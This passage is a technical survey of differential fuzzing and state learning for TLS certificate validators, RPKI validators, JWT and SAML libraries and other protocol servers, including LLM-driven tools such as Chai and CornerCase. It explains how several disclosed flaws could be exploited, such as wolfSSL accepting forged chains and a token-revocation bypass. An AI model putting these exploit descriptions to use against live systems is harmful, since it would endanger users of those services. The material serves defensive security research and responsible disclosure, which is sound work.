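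The team tested OpenSSL, mbed TLS, GnuTLS, NSS and MatrixSSL. They wanted to compare transcert with Columbia University's NEZHA but could not compile NEZHA because it depended on an outdated library. NEZHA's code repository has been read-only since May 2019. The team instead combined NEZHA's selection rule with transcert's mutations, so the result compares two ways to guide a search, not the two original tools.

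After 10,000 steps, transcert had found 71 distinct discrepancies on average and NEZHA's rule had found 50. However, each step took about eight seconds with transcert, mostly to measure coverage, and about half a second with NEZHA's rule. In a one-hour test, NEZHA's rule found 40 discrepancies and transcert found 31. At those speeds, transcert would need about 22 hours to find its 71. NEZHA's rule found about 75 in 30,000 steps, which would take a little over four hours. By this measure, NEZHA's rule is the better choice when time is limited.

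Transcert did find some flaws. In one test, it took a valid chain and deleted the intermediate certificate's subject and the issuer named in the website's certificate. OpenSSL 1.1.1c accepted the altered chain because the two empty names matched. The other four libraries rejected it because the issuer field must not be empty. Nie and colleagues also reported to the standards group that RFC 5280 described the purpose of validation ambiguously, and the group agreed that the RFC's inconsistent terms caused misunderstandings.

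Guidance could not make up for gaps in the starting certificates. The researchers extracted 459 rules from RFC 5280, and transcert's certificates tested 120 of them. Transcert missed 165 of the others because the starting certificates lacked the necessary fields or values. None of the starting certificates had a name constraints extension, for example, so transcert never tested the rules that limit which names an authority may certify.

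Other tools use different search methods. DRLgencert (2018) uses reinforcement learning to choose each modification based on the results of earlier ones. SBDT (2023) focuses on certificate parsers and treats the search for test inputs as an optimisation problem.

### Using the source code and the rules

Trial and error is a poor way to find an input that must have one exact value. *SymCerts* (Chau, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2017) used symbolic execution to test libraries that check certificates. This technique treats parts of the input as unknowns and solves for values that reach each path through a program. Where the code branches on an unknown, the analysis follows both branches and records the condition for each. Every complete path ends in acceptance or rejection, so the conditions together describe the set of certificates a library accepts, A, and the set it rejects, R.

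To compare two libraries, the researchers use a constraint solver to check whether any certificate belongs to both A₁ and R₂, or to both A₂ and R₁. Suppose one library accepts a certificate up to and including its expiry time t, while another requires the current time to be earlier than t. The first accepts when now ≤ t and the second rejects when now ≥ t. Both conditions hold when now = t, and the solver finds this case immediately. To find the same case, a random generator would have to produce a certificate that expired at the exact second of the test.

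The drawback is that every branch can double the number of paths, and certificate code has many branches. Chau and colleagues kept the number manageable by using ordinary values for most fields and making only a few related ones unknown at a time. They also chose libraries with small code bases, which manufacturers often use in connected devices. They analysed nine implementations from four families (axTLS, wolfSSL, mbed TLS and MatrixSSL) and found 48 departures from the standard. Three of the nine had been in the frankencerts study, and they found flaws in those three that the earlier tests had missed.

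One flaw concerned the codes that state what a key may be used for. wolfSSL 3.6.6 and MatrixSSL 3.7.2 compared only the sum of each code's bytes, which is 71 for the code for authenticating a web server. An attacker could ask an authority for a harmless-looking certificate with a custom purpose whose bytes also added up to 71, and use it for a website. The two libraries belong to different families but had the same error, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed it.

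Symbolic execution can also find some omissions without comparing libraries. If a field never appears in the conditions extracted from a library, the library never checked it. This reveals the omission even when every other library has the same one.

RFCcert (2018) starts with the specification instead. As Nie and colleagues describe it, the tool extracts rules from RFCs and builds each certificate to obey or break one rule. Because the tester knows what is wrong with each certificate, a flaw also shows up when all the libraries accept one they are required to reject. In Nie and colleagues' trial, 29 of RFCcert's 89 certificates (about a third) caused disagreement, compared with 4 percent of frankencerts.

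The rules are hard to extract automatically. RFC 5280 states that "Certificate users SHOULD be prepared to gracefully handle such certificates", but a different sentence explains that these are certificates with zero or negative serial numbers. Other requirements contain no keyword like MUST or SHOULD that a program could search for. RFCcert also tests only one rule at a time, and it did not find the flaw exposed by transcert's chain with the empty names, which broke three rules at once.

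### Coverage guidance for routing security

Recent work has extended coverage guidance to inputs that a program can't check in isolation. *Batch Me If You Can* (Schulmann and Vogel, 2026) tested validators for RPKI, a system of signed records that helps routers check which network may announce which internet addresses. To check one record, a validator also needs a certificate, a revocation list and a manifest that contains the record's hash. When the researchers tested a single record, the validator Routinator spent 87 percent of its time on this supporting material. Testing 1,000 records in one batch cut the overhead per record by a factor of 66. However, a normal fuzzer measures only the code that the whole batch reached, so it can't identify which record to keep.

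Schulmann and Vogel's fuzzer, CAT, solves this by continuously reading the validator's execution counters as it runs. It looks for functions that run once per record. If new code runs while such a function's counter stands at 42, the 42nd record probably caused it. CAT keeps that record for further mutation and discards those that reached nothing new. Before the next run, it repairs the hashes and signatures that the mutations broke, except those it changed deliberately. Otherwise the validators would reject most records before reaching the code of interest.

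CAT ran 300 million tests on five validators and found 21 new vulnerabilities. Without coverage for individual records, it found only 15. Guidance based on whole batches improved coverage by only about 2 percent over no guidance.

CAT also compares the validators' answers, but the researchers credit this check with only one of the 21 vulnerabilities. Of the others, 15 caused crashes, one caused a long delay, and four made a validator drop a known valid record that CAT included in every test. The low number may partly reflect CAT's guidance, which rewards tests that reach new code rather than tests that reveal new differences between validators. The one vulnerability found by comparison was in the validator OctoRPKI, which ignored any object whose subject name it had already seen, even if the two objects came from different authorities. An attacker could copy the name used in a victim's record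 and make OctoRPKI ignore that record. This would have been hard to find any other way, because OctoRPKI kept running and processed everything else normally.

### Why the counts are not comparable

The numbers of discrepancies that these tools found are not directly comparable, because the studies counted different things on different software. If n libraries each accept or reject an input, they can disagree in at most 2^n − 2 distinct ways, since two of the 2^n possible outcome vectors are unanimous. That limit is 30 for five libraries, 62 for six, 510 for nine and 4,094 for twelve.

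| Tool | Implementations | Limit with accept/reject only | Reported count | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mucert | 9 | 510 | 17 to 28 | accept/reject vectors |
| NEZHA | 6 | 62 | 521 | vectors with error codes |
| transcert | 5 | 30 | 71 | vectors with error messages |
| SymCerts | 9 | 510 | 48 | departures from the standard |
| CAT | 5 | 30 | 21 | vulnerabilities |

NEZHA and transcert exceed the limit because, like the original frankencerts study, they include the reasons for rejection in the vector. If library i can return eᵢ different errors, the number of vectors with at least one acceptance and one rejection is

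(e₁ + 1)(e₂ + 1)…(eₙ + 1) − e₁e₂…eₙ − 1.

If each library has only one error, this reduces to 2^n − 2, which is 30 vectors for five libraries. With ten errors each, five libraries allow 61,050. A library's developers can therefore raise a tool's score just by splitting one error message into two.

The number of disagreements found with frankencerts depends heavily on the set-up. The original study found 208, Chen and Su found 13, Petsios and colleagues found 10, Nie and colleagues found six, and the 2026 study of certificates from a language model found two. The studies used different libraries, versions and ways of counting.

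Adding a library raises the limit even if it contributes little new information. Adding BoringSSL as the sixth library raises the limit from 30 to 62, but BoringSSL began as a copy of OpenSSL and nearly always agrees with it. Across all of NEZHA's tests, only one pair of results showed the two disagreeing, compared with 33 for OpenSSL and mbed TLS.

A fair comparison would give each tool the same library versions, starting certificates and computing time, and count root causes. Nie and colleagues did part of this. They traced 52 distinct discrepancies to 17 root causes, two of which accounted for seven discrepancies each. Six of the 17 causes involved revocation lists, which the other tools did not test. Frankencerts revealed two of the remaining 11.

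The other tools rank differently when compared by how many of those 11 causes they revealed. NEZHA's rule found about 50 distinct discrepancies in 10,000 steps and RFCcert's 89 certificates found 10, but each revealed four root causes. Only one cause was common to both, so a tester who used only NEZHA's rule would have missed three causes that RFCcert revealed.

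## Language models and agents as test generators

Most of the tools above rely on knowledge of certificates that their designers built in, such as mucert's 37 mutations, and little of that work carries over to other protocols. Large language models have already been trained on specifications, source code and reports of old vulnerabilities. Researchers now use them to generate test inputs, and still compare how implementations handle those inputs to find the ones worth investigating.

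This arrangement tolerates a model's mistakes. A certificate that makes no sense takes only a moment of computing time to test, and if the libraries all reject it, the tester never has to look at it. Some researchers train small models to write certificates in bulk. Others give a large general-purpose model the libraries' results after each attempt and let it choose what to try next.

### Small models that write certificates

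MLCerts, the tool that Paracha and colleagues compared with frankencerts, generates test certificates in bulk. Software stores certificates as binary data, but they can also be written as readable text with named fields. A language model trained on this text learns which fields go together and what their values look like, and can then generate new certificates. A script converts the model's output back into a certificate file and copies in the details of a test authority. The published models include recurrent neural networks, an older and simpler design than the one behind today's chatbots.

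Language models are notorious for hallucinating text that has the right form but is false or meaningless. Paracha and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because a hallucinated certificate can be well-formed enough for a library to parse and still contain values that no authority would issue. Brubaker and colleagues had to insert random strings into their frankencerts to get a similar effect.

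The researchers tested OpenSSL, LibreSSL, GnuTLS, Mbed TLS and MatrixSSL. MLCerts found 26 patterns of disagreement, and transcert found 20. The published datasets contain one million certificates from MLCerts and 30,000 from transcert. If the comparison used all of them, MLCerts needed over 30 times as many certificates to find six more patterns. But transcert takes about eight seconds per certificate, so its 30,000 would take nearly three days.

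Tests with five libraries had already found 26 of 30 patterns, so a better generator could find at most four more. The next comparison used more libraries.

### How Chai searches

*Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to invent tests. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps and sees the result of each before choosing the next. The system covers 47 libraries in eight programming languages. Of these, 13 check certificates, 23 handle JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), and 11 handle SAML. JWTs are signed strings that a website typically issues to users when they log in and checks on their later requests. SAML is an XML format that one organisation's login server uses to confirm a user's identity to another organisation's website.

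Fuzzers for such formats usually rely on a hand-written grammar, and a grammar for SAML does not work for JWTs. Villa and colleagues say that adding a protocol to Chai only requires connecting its libraries and supplying some valid messages. That seems optimistic, since the code for each of their three protocols is 15,000 to 20,000 lines long.

Chai starts each search with a valid message, which it submits unchanged to confirm that the libraries agree about it. The agent then proposes a mutation program, an ordered list of operations from a fixed catalogue, and fills in the details of each operation. In SAML, for example, it can tamper with the digest that a signature covers or change the order of the statements about a user. An ordinary program, the builder, carries out the operations, encodes the result and signs it, so the agent can concentrate on choosing which check to attack. Every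 test is repeatable because the builder always turns the same starting message and mutation program into the same bytes.

Every library receives those bytes and reports whether it accepts them, any reason for rejection, and any identity details it extracted. The agent sees the disagreements so far when it plans its next attempt. A retrieval agent also searches an index of past vulnerabilities in the tested libraries for patterns that might apply. When the libraries disagree about whether to accept a message, Chai schedules further attempts to turn the disagreement into a more serious problem.

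Villa and colleagues run many searches in parallel. Because the searches all use the same model and index, they tend to converge on the best-known attacks and rediscover one another's findings. To reduce this overlap, Chai divides the work into units that each combine an aim, such as getting past the signature check, with one operation from the catalogue. A search has to lease a unit before working on it, and other searches skip that unit while it is leased.

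To choose the next unit, Chai uses UCB1, a standard algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In its usual form, UCB1 gives each unit the score

score = r + √(2 ln N / n)

where r is the unit's average reward so far, n is the number of times it has had a lease, and N is the total number of leases. Suppose that after 100 leases one unit has had 20 with an average reward of 0.5, and another has had four with an average of 0.1. Their scores are about 1.18 and 1.62, so the neglected unit goes next even though it has done worse. Chai rewards only behaviour it has not seen before, so a unit's average falls if it keeps producing the same disagreement. Every unit gets one lease before any gets a second, which stops an early success from using up the budget.

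When a test produces a disagreement, Chai reruns the test. If the result changes, the cause is randomness inside a library. Otherwise, Chai removes the operations one at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the outcome unchanged, much as McKeeman's tool shortened C programs. A classifier then labels what diverged, using only the verdicts and the mutation program. A person reviews every report before it goes to a library's developers.

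### Results on certificates

Chai found 147 distinct patterns of acceptance and rejection with 1,500 certificates and $52.50 in model fees. MLCerts, the strongest of the older tools, found 73 with about 500,000 certificates, at roughly ten times the cost. These costs include model fees and graphics processors but not ordinary computing. Villa and colleagues say Chai used "a thousandth the inputs", but 1,500 is closer to a three-hundredth of 500,000.

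The results cover twelve libraries, which allow 4,094 patterns of disagreement, and Chai and MLCerts each found far fewer than that. Chai found 147 patterns, including 132 that no other tool in the comparison found. MLCerts found 43 that no other tool did, so the two had at most 15 patterns in common. A team that replaced MLCerts with Chai would find more disagreements overall but lose most of those MLCerts had found.

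Most of MLCerts's patterns split the libraries fairly evenly, while in many of Chai's, only a few libraries accepted a certificate that the rest rejected. Villa and colleagues value the latter most because they narrow the likely fault to a few libraries. Those few are not always wrong, however, as GnuTLS's handling of the path length rule showed in the 2014 study.

Chai's bandit rewards new behaviour, which is close to what the comparison measures, so some of Chai's lead may come from this guidance rather than the model's knowledge of protocols. For JWT and SAML, the researchers also built a simple fuzzer that used Chai's builder without the agent. Chai found more than this fuzzer on both protocols, which suggests that the agent-driven search helps in ways that well-formed messages alone do not.

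That knowledge helps, for example, with name constraints, which transcert never tested because its starting certificates lacked them. In Chai, changes to name constraints were among the two most productive groups for certificates, with roughly twice the yield of changes to parsing and encoding. The choice of model mattered less. The researchers ran the searches with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model Kimi K2.6, and all four found disagreements on every protocol for tens of dollars. The best model varied by protocol.

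### A forged chain that wolfSSL accepted

The most serious flaw Chai found was in wolfSSL, formerly CyaSSL, whose TLS code ships in billions of devices.

The flaw affected applications that use wolfSSL's OpenSSL-compatible interface. These applications give wolfSSL the certificate to check, the roots they trust and any intermediate certificates the other side sent. To check the signature on the website's certificate, wolfSSL temporarily adds each intermediate to its internal set of trusted issuers. If an intermediate does not lead to a trusted root, wolfSSL should remove it and reject the chain.

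wolfSSL looked for the certificate to remove by its Subject Key Identifier, an optional field that labels a certificate. If the intermediate had no such field, the search found nothing and the intermediate stayed in the trusted set. It then vouched for the website's certificate, and wolfSSL reported success. An attacker could therefore create an intermediate, leave out one optional field and use it to impersonate a website, without any help from a real authority.

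wolfSSL also accepted chains that ended in a trusted but unrelated root, and chains in which someone had tampered with the intermediate's signature. Two other TLS libraries rejected the same chains. wolfSSL's developers reproduced the problem about 90 minutes after receiving the report, and by the next day they had a patch that worked. The flaw affects stable releases up to 5.9.1, and version 5.9.2 contains the fix.

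The main frankencert run could not have exposed a flaw like this one, however many certificates it used, because every chain had correct signatures and a trusted root.

### Agents that read the source code

Many AI systems for finding vulnerabilities read a program's source code and look for mistakes. Anthropic's Mythos model had audited wolfSSL shortly before, but the audit did not reveal this flaw or a second one that Chai found, which concerned the depth of a chain. Villa and colleagues therefore tested whether two coding agents, Claude Code (with Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5), could find the flaws in the source code. They ran each agent ten times at three levels of help. They told the agents not to use internet sources, and to build and run a working demonstration of anything they found.

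| Hint | Claude Code: depth flaw | Claude Code: missing-identifier flaw | Claude Code: average cost per run | Codex: either flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | $2.15 | 0 of 10 |
| Source file | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | $6.22 | 0 of 10 |
| Commit | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | $3.90 | 0 of 10 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives Claude Code's success rate on the depth flaw as seven in ten without a hint, but the table lists that rate for runs with the source file as a hint.

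According to the table, Claude Code found the depth flaw in every run without a hint, at $2.15 a run, although Villa and colleagues call rediscovery unreliable. Chai found it for $2.05, so reading the code worked just as well for this flaw. Claude Code found the missing-identifier flaw only once in 30 runs, which cost about $123 altogether, while Chai found it for $1.07.

Oddly, hints made Claude Code worse at finding the depth flaw. The file named in the hint contains the missing-identifier flaw, so the hint may have drawn the agent away from the depth flaw.

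The test also favours Chai, because the researchers chose two flaws that Chai had already found. They would need to start from flaws found by other means to learn how many a code-reading agent catches that Chai misses. There must be some, since Chai detects a mistake only when at least two libraries disagree. Chai's dollar figures also leave out the work of connecting the libraries.

### From a harmless difference to a broken application

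Chai sorts disagreements into four classes. All four assume an attacker who can write and submit messages but has no signing keys and no privileged position:

- A *vulnerability* lets this attacker defeat a security decision, as in wolfSSL.
- A *security bug* breaks the specification, but exploiting it takes more than this attacker has.
- An *ambiguity* arises where the specification leaves room for choice or a developer deliberately chose a behaviour, so that each library is defensible by itself.
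- A *non-actionable difference* has no consequence for security.

One example of a security bug was in a PHP library for JWTs. A token can name its audience, the service that should accept it. The library mishandled a malformed audience field, so a token meant for one service could pass the check at another. To exploit this, an attacker would first need a trusted system to sign a token with the malformed field.

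Earlier studies mostly set ambiguities aside because they gave library developers nothing to fix. Villa and colleagues use them to look for vulnerabilities. A library may leave a check to the applications built on it, while the developers of those applications may assume that the library does it. In 2018, this caused a serious vulnerability in the library node-jose. The JWT standards allow a token to carry the key for checking its own signature, and node-jose accepted such keys by default. An attacker could sign a forged token with a new key and include that key in the token. The library left applications to decide which keys to trust, but application developers took a successful check to mean that the token was genuine. Node-jose's developers later made the behaviour optional.

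Chai finds similar cases by starting with a library that lacks some guarantee and looking up which projects use it, directly or through other packages, in a database built from 50,000 important open-source repositories. A coding agent checks each project for that one weakness. It first reads the code and settings and, if the project looks vulnerable, tries an attack in an isolated virtual machine. When an attack works, several agents independently build more complete versions. Chai picks the best and runs it again on a clean machine.

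One ambiguity concerned the encoding of JWT signatures. JWTs use Base64URL, in which each character represents six bits. A 256-bit signature needs 43 characters, which can hold 258 bits, so the last two bits are unused and four different last characters decode to the same signature. Strict libraries accept only the standard encoding, while others ignore the unused bits. One library's developers chose to ignore them to stay compatible with existing tokens.

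Chai traced this behaviour to an open-source application that uses a language model to answer questions from a collection of documents. When the application revokes a token, such as when a user logs out, it adds the token's text to a blacklist. Someone with a copy of the token can change its last character to an equivalent one. The new text isn't on the blacklist, and the library accepts it because it decodes to the same signature. Villa and colleagues confirmed this on a running copy of the application, which rejected the original token after revocation but accepted the altered one. An attacker who obtains a valid token can therefore keep their access until the token expires, even if the user logs out. Someone reading only the application's code could easily miss the problem, because the behaviour that causes it is in the library.

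The other ambiguity they traced involved replayed SAML messages. A signature proves that a login message is authentic but doesn't show whether someone has used it before. Some libraries record used messages, and others leave that to the application. In one widely deployed identity service, one login route recorded them but another didn't, so anyone who captured a victim's login message could use it repeatedly.

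Villa and colleagues report over 100 vulnerabilities. They list 16 flaws in libraries, and they were still investigating most of the others, which are in applications. They had shortlisted 300 projects, and the first audits produced an apparent attack on 159 of them. Preparing each report takes a researcher two to five hours, so 159 reports would take 318 to 795 hours. Researchers may reject some of the findings as they prepare the reports.

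### Tests at the edge of a rule

Language models can also help derive tests from a specification, because they can handle the loosely worded rules that gave RFCcert trouble. mGPTFuzz (2024) used a language model to help fuzz devices that follow Matter, a smart-home standard with a very long specification. RAT (retrieval-augmented testing) used language models to test how OpenSSL, GnuTLS and wolfSSL read certificate revocation lists.

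In *CornerCase*, Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026) focused on inputs at the edge of what a rule allows. They tested 38 implementations of five protocols: HTTP for web pages, DNS for looking up domain names, BGP for routing between networks, SMTP for email, and QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic.

Their tool splits an RFC into sections and gives them to a language model one at a time. The model copies word for word each sentence that restricts what an input may contain or when a program may send it. Keeping the original wording avoids mistakes in paraphrasing and lets a tester trace every test back to its rule. If a sentence refers to another section, the tool adds the relevant text. The tool also gives the model a description of the test set-up, so that the model can leave out rules the set-up cannot test.

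In a second step, the model writes tests for each rule, with values just below, at and just above the limit. In DNS, for example, each part of a domain name can be 1 to 63 bytes long, so natural tests would use lengths of 0, 1, 63 and 64. When the researchers asked a model to write tests from a whole RFC in one go, it missed rules and subtle limits. The two-step method found up to 22 times as many disagreements.

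CornerCase produces hundreds of disagreements per protocol, so the bottleneck is now understanding them rather than finding them. Some are real bugs, but others come from mistakes in how the testers configured a program or from behaviour that the specification arguably permits. A language model tags each disagreement with the rule it concerns and whether the input was barely valid or barely invalid. The tool uses these tags to group related cases, and the model drafts bug reports for a person to check and edit. Singha and colleagues reported 42 anomalies to developers, who have acknowledged 26 as bugs and fixed 18.

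The tag also records whether the model classified the input as one a program should accept. But CornerCase reports only disagreements between implementations, so it does not use that classification when every implementation breaks a rule in the same way.

One of the bugs was in the web server h2o. If a request contained %00, the code for a null character, h2o redirected the client to the same address with a slash added, which could cause an endless redirect loop. Another web server, Caddy, passed the null character on to the file system and returned an internal error. In BGP, a router must reject a route that already includes the router's own group of networks, because traffic could otherwise loop. GoBGP accepted such a route, while FRR and Batfish rejected it.

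The bug in the mail server Mailpit depended on the order of commands. In SMTP, the client names the sender with MAIL FROM, names the recipients, and then sends the message. It must not start a second message before it has finished or cancelled the first. CornerCase sent another MAIL FROM after the server had accepted a recipient. Most servers returned an error or closed the connection, but Mailpit returned a success reply. Each command was valid by itself, so no test that sent a single command could have revealed the bug.

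## Fuzzing message exchanges and comparing state machines

Mailpit's bug appeared only when commands arrived in a particular order. Most of the tests described so far send a single certificate or message and record a single result, but protocols involve exchanges of messages, which are harder to test.

The correct reply to a message depends on the messages before it. A file server should refuse to create a directory before the user logs in but allow it afterwards. To test the code that creates directories, a fuzzer has to log in first, and random changes to the login messages will make the login fail.

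Cryptography adds another obstacle. In a TLS handshake, each side's Finished message contains a keyed hash of the earlier handshake messages. If a fuzzer changes one byte of an earlier message, a Finished message copied from an old recording no longer matches. The tester therefore needs software that computes keys and hashes as the handshake proceeds.

Timing and randomness also create false differences. TLS servers put fresh random values in their replies, so two correct servers will not send the same bytes. A slow server may reply after the tester has stopped waiting, which looks the same as never replying.

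### Fuzzing a server through its replies

*AFLNET* (Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2020) extended coverage-guided fuzzing from single files to message exchanges. The tool starts with recorded traffic between a real client and the server. It treats the status code in each reply as the server's current state and builds a map of the states and the transitions between them.

To test a chosen state, AFLNet splits a recorded sequence of messages M into three parts, M = ⟨M₁, M₂, M₃⟩. M₁ brings the server to the chosen state, M₂ contains the messages to change, and M₃ is the rest. AFLNet then sends ⟨M₁, mutate(M₂), M₃⟩. It leaves M₁ unchanged so that the server still reaches the chosen state, and it sends M₃ because the effects of a change may show up only in later replies.

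Pham and colleagues illustrate this with LightFTP, a small file server. In the recording, the client sends USER foo and gets code 331 (password required), then sends PASS foo and gets 230 (logged in). If AFLNet picks state 331, it keeps USER foo and might change the next message to PASS bar. The server then replies with 530 (not logged in), both to that message and to the later commands for creating and opening a directory. Code 530 is new, so AFLNet adds it to the map and keeps the sequence for further mutation. It also keeps sequences that reach new parts of the server's source code.

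The researchers compared AFLNet with a version of the fuzzer AFL that could use a network but did not track states. AFLNet covered 121 percent more branches, mainly because of its lead on LightFTP. On Live555, a video streaming server, the two were about equal, which the researchers attribute partly to Live555's shorter message exchanges. AFLNet also found two critical vulnerabilities in Live555.

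AFLNet is slow because it works through real network connections. *APFuzz* (2026) explains that AFLNet has to add delays between messages and reset the server after every test. AFLNet also has no access to cryptographic keys. According to *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine* (2024), it can therefore test only the part of the TLS handshake before the two sides agree on keys.

### What a crash reveals

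AFLNet uses server states to choose its tests, but it reports a bug only if the server crashes. Crashes are a good oracle for memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

Suppose LightFTP had accepted the wrong password and replied with 230, as it did to the right one. AFLNet had already recorded that state and that transition, so it would have discarded the sequence unless the sequence also reached new code. Comparing LightFTP with another file server would have exposed the bug, because the other server would have replied with 530.

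*AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports that AFLNet stumbled on an undocumented shortcut in Live555 that let a client go straight from the initial state to playing a video. AFLNet kept the message sequence because it was new, and mutated it until it exposed a critical vulnerability. The shortcut itself already departed from the protocol, but AFLNet had no rule for reporting it.

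### Repeatable conversations

*InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026) avoids many of these difficulties by testing protocols inside a simulator. Some wireless protocols come with a program that simulates several devices in one process, with an artificial clock and a fixed random seed. The same input then always produces the same sequence of messages. Even a recorded packet with a counter or an integrity code is valid when the tool replays it, because the simulated devices generate the same values each time.

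InterceptFuzz records the packets that pass between the simulated devices and stores them in a tree. Each point in the tree stands for the sequence of packets that leads to it. A test input is a number identifying a point, followed by a packet. If point 3 comes after packets A and B, the input [3][D] makes the tool replay A and B and then deliver D. An ordinary fuzzer, such as AFL++, can mutate the input without any information about the protocol. Each run changes only one packet, but packets that reach new code join the tree, so later tests can build on them.

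The researchers tested OpenThread, an implementation of the Thread protocol for connected devices, and simulated versions of Wi-Fi and the mobile standard LTE. InterceptFuzz covered significantly more branches than its two competitors on OpenThread and Wi-Fi, and the researchers found seven new kinds of crash in OpenThread.

One competitor was an adaptation of AFLNet. The other, Concat, joins all the messages into one file with markers between them and lets AFL++ mutate the file. Pham and colleagues had dismissed this approach as inefficient, partly because it mutates every message equally. Yet Concat covered more branches than the AFLNet adaptation in every run on OpenThread and Wi-Fi, and it found the same OpenThread crashes as InterceptFuzz, though some of them less reliably. This suggests that a modern fuzzing engine can matter as much as a model of the protocol's states. It doesn't show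 that tracking states is useless, because the AFLNet adaptation also used a different engine from Concat.

Few open-source wireless protocols have a suitable simulator, and InterceptFuzz's main oracle is still the crash.

### Comparing replies to a ClientHello

A tester comparing servers has to decide when two replies count as the same. Walz and Sikora's *Exploiting Dissent* (2017) made this manageable by testing only the ClientHello, the first message of a TLS handshake. The client and server have not yet agreed on keys at that point, so the test messages need no valid cryptography.

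They started with a single 305-byte ClientHello from OpenSSL and represented it as a tree. The message contains lists of entries, and many parts have a field giving their length. The generator picks a part at random and changes it. It can delete, empty, duplicate or shorten the part, alter a number, insert random bytes, or build a new part with the right syntax. After each change, the generator tosses a coin to determine whether to make another, so most messages end up with only a few changes.

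Shortening a list makes its length field wrong, along with the length fields of everything that contains the list. The generator repairs these lengths, working upwards from the changed part, because most servers would otherwise reject the message before reaching any interesting code. In half of the cases, however, it skips each repair with a probability of one half, to test whether servers check lengths properly.

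Walz and Sikora sent the messages to OpenSSL, BoringSSL, wolfSSL, mbed TLS and MatrixSSL. They gave all five servers the same certificate and set TLS 1.2 as the highest version. To compare the replies, they reduced each one to a short code, in two ways:

- The coarse code records only whether the server replied with a ServerHello, and so agreed to continue.
- The fine code also records the type of any alert, or that no message arrived within 100 milliseconds.

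Both codes remove the random values that would make every reply look different, but they also remove information that may matter, such as the TLS version the server chose. Comparing codes alone would therefore miss a bug in MatrixSSL, which chose TLS 1.1 if a client offered a version newer than TLS 1.2, although both sides supported 1.2.

The set-up tested about 55 messages a second, or 100,000 in half an hour. With the fine code, these messages produced 76 percent more distinct discrepancies than messages from the next best of three other tools, and 17 percent more with the coarse code. NEZHA, which had done well on certificates, found fewer than AFL. Walz and Sikora suspect this was because NEZHA had only one message to start from, compared with 1,000 certificates in the certificate tests.

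They traced the discrepancies to 16 root causes. The most serious was in MatrixSSL, which determined the end of a ClientHello in two inconsistent ways. A ClientHello has its own length field, and so does the record that carries it. MatrixSSL ignored the message's length and continued to the end of the record when it read the client's options, but it stopped at the message's stated length when it computed the hash for the Finished message.

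An attacker between the client and the server could therefore append options to the record and correct only the record's length. MatrixSSL would act on the added options but leave them out of the hash, so the Finished messages would still match and neither side would notice. Walz and Sikora saw no obvious way to exploit this with the options that MatrixSSL supported, but it defeated a check that the security of TLS depends on.

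wolfSSL made a similar mistake with a different result. It treated extra data at the end of a ClientHello as the start of the next message. This broke the standard but did not appear to cause a security problem.

The tests reached only about 27 percent of the MatrixSSL code that reads incoming messages. Most of the rest handles later messages, so a fuzzer can reach it only by completing the earlier steps.

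### How state learning works

State learning infers a program's state machine from its replies to chosen sequences of messages. A state machine is a set of states with rules for how each input moves the program from one state to another. The process has five steps:

1. The tester chooses an alphabet, which is a short list of abstract inputs such as "ClientHello" and "Finished".
2. A program called a mapper turns each abstract input into a real message and reduces each reply to an abstract output.
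3. The learner sends sequences of inputs, resetting the tested program before each one, and records the outputs.
4. From these records it builds a hypothesis, a state machine that would have given the same outputs.
5. It looks for a counterexample, a sequence for which the hypothesis predicts the wrong output. If it finds one, it corrects the hypothesis and searches again. Otherwise it stops.

Hostname matching is a simple case because each input is one character and the result is only accept or reject. When a browser connects to a website, it must check that the site's name matches a name in the certificate. A certificate may contain a wildcard, so that `*.example.com` covers `shop.example.com`. *HVLearn* (Sivakorn, Argyros and colleagues, 2017) applied state learning to this check in six libraries and two applications.

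With a certificate for *.a.a and an alphabet of only the letter a and the dot, the learner has to work out which beginnings of a hostname lead to the same state. It adds the same ending to each and checks whether the program accepts the resulting name. Adding ".a.a" to either "a" or "aa" gives an accepted name, and no other ending distinguishes the two, so they lead to the same state. Adding ".a.a" to the empty string gives ".a.a", which a correct program rejects, so the starting state is a different one.

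The machines for Mbed TLS, MatrixSSL and Python's library accepted one or more letters followed by ".a.a", as expected. GnuTLS, Java's library and the application HttpClient also accepted ".a.a", with nothing in place of the wildcard. OpenSSL accepted ".a", and cURL accepted "a.a.a.", with an extra dot at the end.

Most of the work is in searching for counterexamples. The first hypothesis is usually a one-state machine that rejects every string, and it is hard to disprove because almost every random string really is a wrong hostname. HVLearn first replaces the wildcard in a pattern such as *.aaa.aaa with an ordinary character, which gives it a name that should match. For that pattern and a two-character alphabet, HVLearn needed 226 queries to learn Python's machine, compared with 28,415 for a standard search.

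A program can run two state machines side by side and list the paths on which one accepts a name and the other rejects it. On average, each pair of the eight implementations differed in 121 ways. As with the discrepancies between certificate checkers, a difference is not necessarily a flaw.

Sivakorn and colleagues found eight kinds of standards violations. In one, MatrixSSL looked for the website's name in a certificate's old "common name" field, even when the certificate had the newer list of alternative names that should replace it. A certificate authority that follows the newer rules may check only the list. An attacker could then request a certificate that lists www.attacker.com but has www.bank.com as its common name, and MatrixSSL would accept it for www.bank.com.

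The learned machines can also substitute for a missing specification. The researchers computed the set of names that every implementation accepts. For *.a.a, this set matched the expected rule exactly, even when they left out the three correct implementations, because the others all made different mistakes. But a name that every implementation wrongly accepts would stay in the set.

### A forbidden path through the handshake

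De Ruiter and Poll, in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), used state learning on nine TLS implementations. Their mapper was in effect a TLS client that could send messages in any order. It kept track of keys and earlier messages so it could encrypt and compute hashes whenever the learner's next message required it. It also had outputs for silence, a closed connection and a reply that it could not decrypt.

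The main alphabet for servers had eight messages, which can form 32,768 sequences of length five, but the learner needed only about 1,800 queries and nine minutes for one version of GnuTLS. It avoided many queries by never extending a sequence after the server had closed the connection. With a larger alphabet, this cut the queries in the search for counterexamples from 68,578 to 4,126.

The drawing below simplifies what they found in Java's TLS library. Each arrow shows the client's message, then a slash and the server's reply. A correct server should end the connection when it receives any message without an arrow.

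```
START
  |  ClientHello / ServerHello, Certificate, ServerHelloDone
  v
HELLO RECEIVED
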